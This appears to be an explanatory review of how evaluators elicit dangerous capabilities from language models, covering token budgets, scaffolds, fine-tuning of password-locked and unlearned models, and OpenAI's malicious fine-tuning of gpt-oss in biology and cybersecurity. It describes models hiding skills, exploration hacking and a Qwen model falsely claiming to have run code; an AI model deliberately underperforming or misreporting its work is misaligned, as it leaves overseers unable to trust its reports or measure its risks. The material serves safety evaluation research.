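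The power law is also approximate. As an illustration, AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. That is roughly a thousandfold rise from a minute to an hour, which is only 60 times as long, so the figures grow faster than the formula allows. The fit also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget, which would tend to make it underestimate the growth. Some long tasks need surprisingly few tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

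Extra tokens can let an agent finish a long task that it was already able to do, or make more attempts at one it usually gets wrong. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* draws this distinction and suggests that extra attempts often help little relative to the computing they use. For example, the time horizon might double for every eightfold increase in computing. At that rate, 20 times as many tokens would lengthen the horizon about 2.7 times. AISI's estimate rose sevenfold, which suggests that the low token cap had been stopping agents partway through tasks they could do.

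### Where extra tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. Many written biology questions resemble HealthBench in giving little feedback, so the cyber results are a poor guide to how much a larger budget would change a biology score.

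Scores on some software tests also level off early. In late 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

Longer software projects can use far more computing. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of these projects in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch estimate that it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The models had probably seen the original programs during training. Epoch AI found that they also rebuilt some programs that passed a check for memorisation,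 but could not rule out that memorisation helped.

Scores can also barely rise with a larger budget because the test is too easy. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's results on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with and without a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt. Removing the limit raised the model's success rate only from 91.5% to 94.0%, mostly because it had already solved nearly all the tasks within the limit. That result is weak evidence of what a larger budget would do on harder tasks.

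### What large budgets cost

AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a developer or government institute could easily afford. Showing that success is very rare costs much more. To put a user's chance of success in 100 tries below 1%, an evaluator would need 30,000 runs that all fail. For a single task, those runs would cost about $300,000 at $10 each, or about $7.5 million for a project that costs $251 per run. One attempt at a MirrorCode task cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*.

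Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty works, each success costs $200 on average. The cost per success is high when the token budget for each attempt is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget that gives the lowest cost per success.

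That budget suits an attacker who wants many cheap break-ins. Someone who needs to get into one valuable system may be willing to spend far more, so results at the lowest budget do not give an upper bound on what a model can do. To find one, evaluators need to know the budget beyond which the model stops solving new tasks. AISI is trying to identify such budgets and to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

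The right budget differs between models. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of electronic circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra had an average score of 0.75 with about 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with about 35 million. The right budget also changes over time, because falling prices let attackers buy more attempts with a model that developers have already tested. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the security researcher Heelan expects the main limit on a group's attacks to become the number of tokens it can process rather than the number of hackers it employs. In his experiments, agents built more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six.

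Outsiders often cannot tell what computing budget was used to produce a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, including developers' own reports, and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

### Gains from better scaffolds

Better scaffolds have produced very large gains in the past, as with GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws. METR more recently found much less to gain from switching between established scaffolds. It compared its own two usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. In ReAct, the agent acts, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before the agent proceeds.

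Neither Claude Code nor Codex did clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. In METR's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, although the sets of tasks were not identical. One possible reason is that coding products are designed to be used with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user. An evaluator who tests a model only in its developer's own product could therefore understate its ability to work alone.

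Access to tools can matter more than the choice between two good scaffolds. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific work, tools raised accuracy on one group of tasks from nearly zero to about two thirds. GPT-5.2-Codex could not carry out a complete multi-stage cyber operation in Irregular's test, but Irregular notes in *Model Evaluation* that finding the most the model can do may require other scaffolds and elicitation methods.

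The best scaffold can also depend on the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, using either separate attempts or a loop in which the model revised its work after feedback. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. By 20,000 tokens, the loop reached at least 97.8%, while separate attempts levelled off well below 100%. An evaluator who tried only separate attempts would have seen little gain from a larger budget and might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

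## Why can fine-tuning bring out more than prompting does?

Unlike a better scaffold or a larger token budget, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, which can raise a test score in three ways. It can remove refusals, so the model attempts tasks it would otherwise decline. It can bring out a skill that the model has but does not show when prompted. It can also teach the model to do something it could not do before.

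An evaluator who sees a score of zero needs to know the cause, because it determines what an attacker would need. If the model has the skill but refused, an attacker needs only a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal. If the skill is latent, a few training examples may bring it out. If the skill is missing, the attacker has to find enough material to teach it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent skill and a missing one can produce the same score before training.

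*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it performs well on typical examples of the task, and possessing it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary supplies the skill. By this definition, evaluators can hardly ever rule out a capability, because possible prompts of just 20 tokens far outnumber the particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

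Fine-tuning avoids much of this guesswork. For each training example, the algorithm calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to make the right answer more likely. The evaluator needs good answers, or a way to recognise them, but does not need to know what prompt wording would produce them.

### What a helpful-only model already shows

Prompting a helpful-only model avoids refusals and shows any skill that the evaluators' prompts and scaffolds can bring out. It misses skills that appear only with prompts the evaluators didn't try, and any that an attacker could add through further training.

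Some reluctance may survive helpful-only training. Redwood Research expects that developers can remove most of it by including some dangerous tasks in that training, since a model that holds back in the evaluation would probably hold back on those tasks too. Another problem is that a model told to fool a detector might imitate what a person would write in reply to that instruction, without working out how to fool the detector.

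Prompting is more practical for developers because they can use one helpful-only model for many different tests, whereas fine-tuning requires suitable training tasks for each capability.

### Skills hidden behind a password

To measure how well fine-tuning recovers hidden skills, researchers need a model whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

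For the coding version, they started with a capable 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further on GPT-4's solutions to programming problems. They also trained a much smaller model, which did badly on the same problems. They then trained the larger model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and the small model's answers when it did not. Most of the prompts without the password contained a wrong one, so the model could not treat any odd sentence as the password. The finished model coded well with the password and about as badly as the small model without it.

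The researchers did the same for mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They then fine-tuned each locked model without using the password and compared its score with the one it got when given the password.

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, if the researchers trained the model on it many times. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On MMLU, examples in the prompt were a poor substitute for fine-tuning, because the researchers had trained the locked model to answer badly even when the prompt contained a correctly answered question.

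Recovery also extended to problems outside the training examples. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, a model did as well on the other areas as if it had seen examples from all of them. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, and training on either coding or mathematics recovered performance on both. Results on MMLU varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on biology examples may learn to answer correctly in general more easily than it learns to answer correctly only in biology.

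Evaluators who lack good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a right answer. The researchers tested this case with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successes. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, repeating this process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and on explaining mistakes. It worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a small model that was very bad at the subject, because there were too few right answers to reward. Training the locked model briefly on mediocre demonstrations first helped, because it then produced some right answers to reward.

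Reinforcement learning suits cyber tests better than biology tests because a program can check thousands of exploits but cannot check whether a laboratory protocol would work.

When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden ability, and more data did not fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

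These models were probably easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden skill would be, perhaps because the researchers had specifically trained them to perform well when given the password. In a separate experiment, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) offers a possible reason. It found that fine-tuning changes a model's original capabilities only slightly, and that further training can revive a capability that seems lost.

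In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried a more robust lock using circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal signals a model needs to produce a good answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. The researchers found that combining techniques helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it. Their results also suggest that if prompts recover a model's ability on a written exam, that is weak evidence that the same prompts would work on an open-ended task, which is usually closer to the real danger.

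### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, made using eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's parameters or internal signals.

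The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and random guessing would get about 25%. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt-based attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack to 66%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Each fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One method resisted most of the attacks, but it also damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluently.

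Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI then tried its own attacks, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. So the score after fine-tuning was usually at least as high as an unknown prompt might achieve, but five exceptions in 65 are too many to treat this as a guarantee. All the models were derived from one small model, so other models may behave differently.

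Fine-tuning had no such advantage on the original model, before anything was removed from it. The best prompt-based attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. If prompting already brings out a model's knowledge, a little fine-tuning may add nothing.

### Cheap improvements after release

Attackers can also add skills that a model never had, and this can be cheap compared with building it. The best-known estimate is in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviews published techniques for improving finished models, such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it to reason step by step, and fine-tuning it on better data.

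Because these techniques had been tested on different benchmarks, the researchers converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C and then improves it with some technique. If an unimproved model would need an amount C′ to reach the same score, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training the original model with five times as much computing. Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it outperformed GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training.

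Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The researchers cited an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, which many more people could afford.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and some of their extrapolations gave gains in the thousands or even above a million, which they considered implausible. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks, whereas more original training tends to improve a model broadly. The researchers still proposed a "safety buffer", a margin that allows for later improvements,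 and the case for it does not depend on the exact numbers.

Later research has found that very small changes to a model can have large effects. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), reinforcement learning on 13 parameters raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a grade-school math test from 76% to 91%. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the 13 parameters hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the training probably brought out ability that the model already had.

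The type of training also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy worked answers, reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters. An evaluator who tried only that method would have missed about half of the improvement.

### How fine-tuning falls short without deceit

A model that deliberately resisted training would be a problem for evaluators, but fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons.

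Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a skill when there are too few examples. A single demonstration was often enough for the password-locked models, probably because they had recently learned a way of answering with the password and only had to use it without the password. A natural skill may need many more demonstrations, and an expert might take days to write a good one for a long cyber operation. Large training sets have a different weakness, according to Redwood Research. If a model underperforms on only a few of many tasks, correcting those few barely improves its average result, so training may not correct them. This can matter a great deal if success at any one of the tasks would be dangerous.

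Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to do what the demonstrator did, so a weak demonstrator can hold the model below its own best performance. People can partly compensate for being less capable by working longer. Redwood Research gives the example of a person who spends a week on an action that an agent produces in five minutes. But models may have advantages that extra time does not make up for. For instance, a model might recognise who runs an anonymous social media account from the style of the posts, which a human tester in a hurry probably could not do.

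Even an excellent human demonstration may suit a model badly. For example, agents on RE-Bench checked their scores far more often than people did, so human demonstrations might have suited them badly. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model find its own methods, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. If there are very many possible strategies, the model may never try the best one.

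Redwood Research also describes a way fine-tuning might fail with future models. A model could become able to learn over a month of use by generalizing from shorter tasks. If developers have no reliable way to train a model directly on month-long tasks, they may not be able to bring out this ability by fine-tuning.

All of these failures make the score too low, so even a score obtained after fine-tuning may be only a lower bound.

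### Does fine-tuning measure the model or the training?

Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task can teach it the task, so a developer might object that the score reflects the training and not the model. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt. If evaluators trained a model to do this and it succeeded, they would learn almost nothing about the original model.

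Evaluators can reduce this problem by training on some tasks and testing on different ones. Training tasks that are too similar to the test tasks may teach the model the skill, while tasks that are too different may not bring it out.

The amount a model has to learn is another clue. Donoway and colleagues measure this with a quantity called excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising the correct answer is to it, in bits. After training, the evaluator measures the average surprise on new examples. The quantity adds up the differences:

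EDL = Σ (surprise at example i before training on it − average surprise after all training)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models start with a surprise of 10 bits per answer and finish with 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after one example, so its total surprise above the final level is 9 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 4.5 bits above that level, so its total is 4,500 bits. Both models could have the same scores before and after training, even though the first needed only a hint about what to do and the second had to learn the task.

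Teaching a model new facts can take many more examples than getting it to use facts it already knows. If a task depends on 100 separate facts and each training example covers one of them at random, a learner needs about 520 examples on average to see them all. A model that already knows the facts may need only one example to show it what kind of answer the evaluator wants. *Bits That Count* reports that, in many cases, a few bits of information from a single example can unlock a large part of a language model's best performance.

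Evaluators can also limit how much of the model they train. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this on an open-weight Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Another team's large search had found prompts that triggered this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the parameters in a small add-on. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level produced by training the whole add-on, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. When they trained all of the add-on's parameters, this difference disappeared. The experiment tested behaviours, not skills, and the researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. But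 it supports both sides of the objection, since only the light training separated the behaviour the model already had from the two it did not.

Whether fine-tuning unlocked a skill or taught it matters much less when an attacker could do the same training, because a model that can help build a weapon is equally dangerous either way. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, a thief could fine-tune a stolen one, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In these cases, evaluators need to ask what an attacker could achieve with the data, expertise and computing available to them, as OpenAI did before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025.

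Whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or unlocked one it already had matters more when users can only prompt the model. These users can't reach a skill that evaluators had to teach, so a score that includes it overstates the danger. But they could still reach an unlocked skill if someone later finds a prompt that brings it out. Evaluators can help readers judge which is more likely by reporting how many fine-tuning examples they used, where the examples came from, and how the score rose as they added more.

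## What happened when developers fine-tuned a model for the worst case?

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 as open-weight models, so anyone could fine-tune them. Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. They called this malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

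Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is of little use when an attacker can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High capability threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers wanted to know how close fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b to that threshold, and whether the model would add much to what existing open-weight models could do. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but they left that out because the model was far from High in that area and they did not expect a little more training to bring it to that level.

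### The assumed attacker

The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can train gpt-oss further but cannot build a model of similar quality from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers would have software as good, so this choice errs on the side of caution. However, METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that it excluded groups with more resources than the assumed attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

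The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate on them almost to zero. The model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained one version further for biology and another for cybersecurity.

### Biology scores rose

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. They compared it with human experts on each of four main tests.

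| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

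Scores rose substantially on many biology tests during fine-tuning. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have underestimated what a modified copy could do on this test.

The model did much worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill tested by ProtocolQA. The researchers had noticed this weakness early and added training data aimed at it, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model reached the median expert's score of 42%. The model also cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual.

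SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests of biological knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released, and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing.

The researchers report trying extra computing power on only one biology test, Tacit Knowledge, and it did not improve the score. They had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. This method can correct occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help when most of the copies lack the fact needed to answer.

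### Cyber scores barely moved

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but sites containing solutions were blocked. The researchers kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

The score on those professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed 3 percentage points below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints, but the two sources differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", while OpenAI reports in its model card that no model solved any scenario even with them.

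The researchers also tried other ways to raise the scores. They had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best, and they fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a stronger internal model. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's level.

They then estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again. They fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

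pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced group could make 367 attempts in private, for instance while searching open-source code for flaws, but that an intruder on a live system would risk detection. The assumed attacker could easily afford that many attempts. AISI's later runs, which used up to 50 million tokens, cost an average of $10 each, and even at that price 367 attempts would cost about $3,700 per challenge.

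The figure of 367 is very uncertain, and the researchers call their method naive. OpenAI normally ran 16 attempts at each challenge. If the curve is based on those attempts, it extrapolates to more than 20 times as many. Singh and Singh proved that a few attempts per task cannot generally determine the success rate over many more.

### Why the two domains differed

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from browsing, and neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The answer to a biology question is often in the literature, but a security challenge requires the model to work out how one particular program fails.

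This explanation also suggests that the model learned fairly little from the biology training. If most of the gain came from ending refusals and adding a browser, a helpful-only version with a good browser would probably have shown much of the same gain without that training.

In cybersecurity, the model mostly made the mistakes of a weak agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. OpenAI had trained it extensively to work as an agent before the study, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred more security challenges made little difference.

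That plausibly explains why this training failed to raise the scores, but other methods might still raise them. A better scaffold might correct some of these mistakes, for example by keeping track of time or preventing the agent from giving up early. OpenAI says in the model card that its capture-the-flag scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. In the same document, it describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities".

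### What the comparison with o3 shows

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both domains. On the four main biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 only on Tacit Knowledge, by one point, and it did worse than o3 on the cyber tests. If gpt-oss could do no more than o3 even after hostile training, it was below High too, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached that conclusion after reviewing the tests.

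The comparison has some strengths. In biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals did not lower its score. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. They gave specialist training to gpt-oss but not to o3, which should have favoured gpt-oss.

But the argument works only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly. That classification was a close call in biology. METR points out that o3 had exceeded the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations at the time, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated a later model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology shortly before the gpt-oss release. There was more room for error in cybersecurity, because OpenAI judged all its released models to be well below the threshold.

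The argument also assumes that a lower score means less danger. Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, and a model that does worse on these could still be more useful for a step that nobody tested. Written answers about laboratory problems also may not predict how much a model would help in a laboratory.

Even if gpt-oss and o3 were equally capable, their risks would differ, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and restrict access to it but cannot recall gpt-oss. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what people can already get.

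The researchers compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often by a small margin, and it was clearly better only on TroubleshootingBench. Without fine-tuning or browsing, gpt-oss usually had at least one other model at or near its level. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models for harm, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' biological abilities but would not substantially advance them. The abstract of the 2026 ICLR conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

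The result of such a comparison depends on which models are available. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers who consider only marginal risk could together reach a dangerous level through a series of releases that each add little risk. To prevent this, developers also need to assess the absolute risk of each release.

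### How the researchers may have undershot the maximum

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why an attacker might get more out of the model than they did. The first is that their training sets were small and had gaps. The cyber set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no zero-days, flaws a program's developers do not yet know about. Someone with a private collection of real exploits could train the model on material much closer to an actual attack.

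The developers also used simple scaffolds. Other researchers had achieved better cybersecurity results with systems that track progress and assign parts of the task to separate agents. An attacker could build such a system after gpt-oss was released, add specialist software, or combine the model with others. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open models can also become more capable when trained on a stronger model's outputs.

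Their third reason is that OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data, and the researchers did not put it back. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces, so it is a poor way to restore missing facts. It would also miss skills that a model avoided using during training, a behaviour known as exploration hacking.

The OpenAI study is a serious test of one kind of attack, hostile fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such testing necessary before developers publish a model's weights, but says a worst-case analysis should also cover methods such as editing the model's parameters directly, steering its internal signals and merging it with other models. By that standard, the study's results are still lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

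Random error matters too, because some of the confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, especially in the cyber tests. The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge, for example, came from a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version, o3 ranks first on that test.

### What outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. The three submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

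METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of these, but the table in METR's account adds up to eight. METR considered six of its recommendations urgent, and says five of those were implemented and one was partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for better elicitation, but only two of the six for additional tests.

Some of the changes improved the evidence considerably. METR asked OpenAI to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, and to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA. It also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA because that test seemed so important to the classification. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

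The scoring error made the models look more dangerous than they were, so a careful review can lower an estimate as well as raise it. An error in the other direction could have hidden a dangerous ability on the one test where o3 scored below the experts.

OpenAI declined some requests. One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried this in cybersecurity and did not expect it to add much elsewhere. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test provided the same signal.

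METR's most important unresolved request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR could therefore judge whether the researchers had tried hard to raise the scores, but not whether the resulting scores were low enough.

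Even the published comparisons are hard to interpret. OpenAI's model card describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, but Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th-percentile expert score. Readers cannot tell which of these standards, if either, marks the boundary of High.

METR's review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days, which ruled out large new experiments. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

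### Whether removing dangerous text survives fine-tuning

OpenAI's filtering might make gpt-oss safer if attackers could not easily restore the missing knowledge, but gpt-oss itself provides little evidence on whether they could. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI used roughly half the usual amount of several kinds of biology data in the original training. Compared with o4-mini, which had the full amount, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training the model on more biology text. This inference is weak because half of a very large collection may still cover most of the same facts, and documents that the filter removed entirely could matter more.

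O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering more directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on the same data after a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects.

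The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Defences added after the original training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and Che and colleagues' attacks on unlearned models used at most 16 steps. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while a model that was never trained on the material has to learn it.

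Ten thousand steps is still not much for a serious attacker. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost their makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble.

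The filtered models could also answer questions about hazardous biology by using a paper's abstract that the researchers had put in the prompt. Circuit breaking, the technique behind the more robust password lock, blocked this when the researchers used it alone. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. An attacker who can find the right document could also just read it, so the model may help less in that case.

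Evaluators who fine-tune a filtered model and then test it from memory can underestimate what it could do with a search engine. OpenAI's biology test avoided that mistake by combining fine-tuning with browsing.

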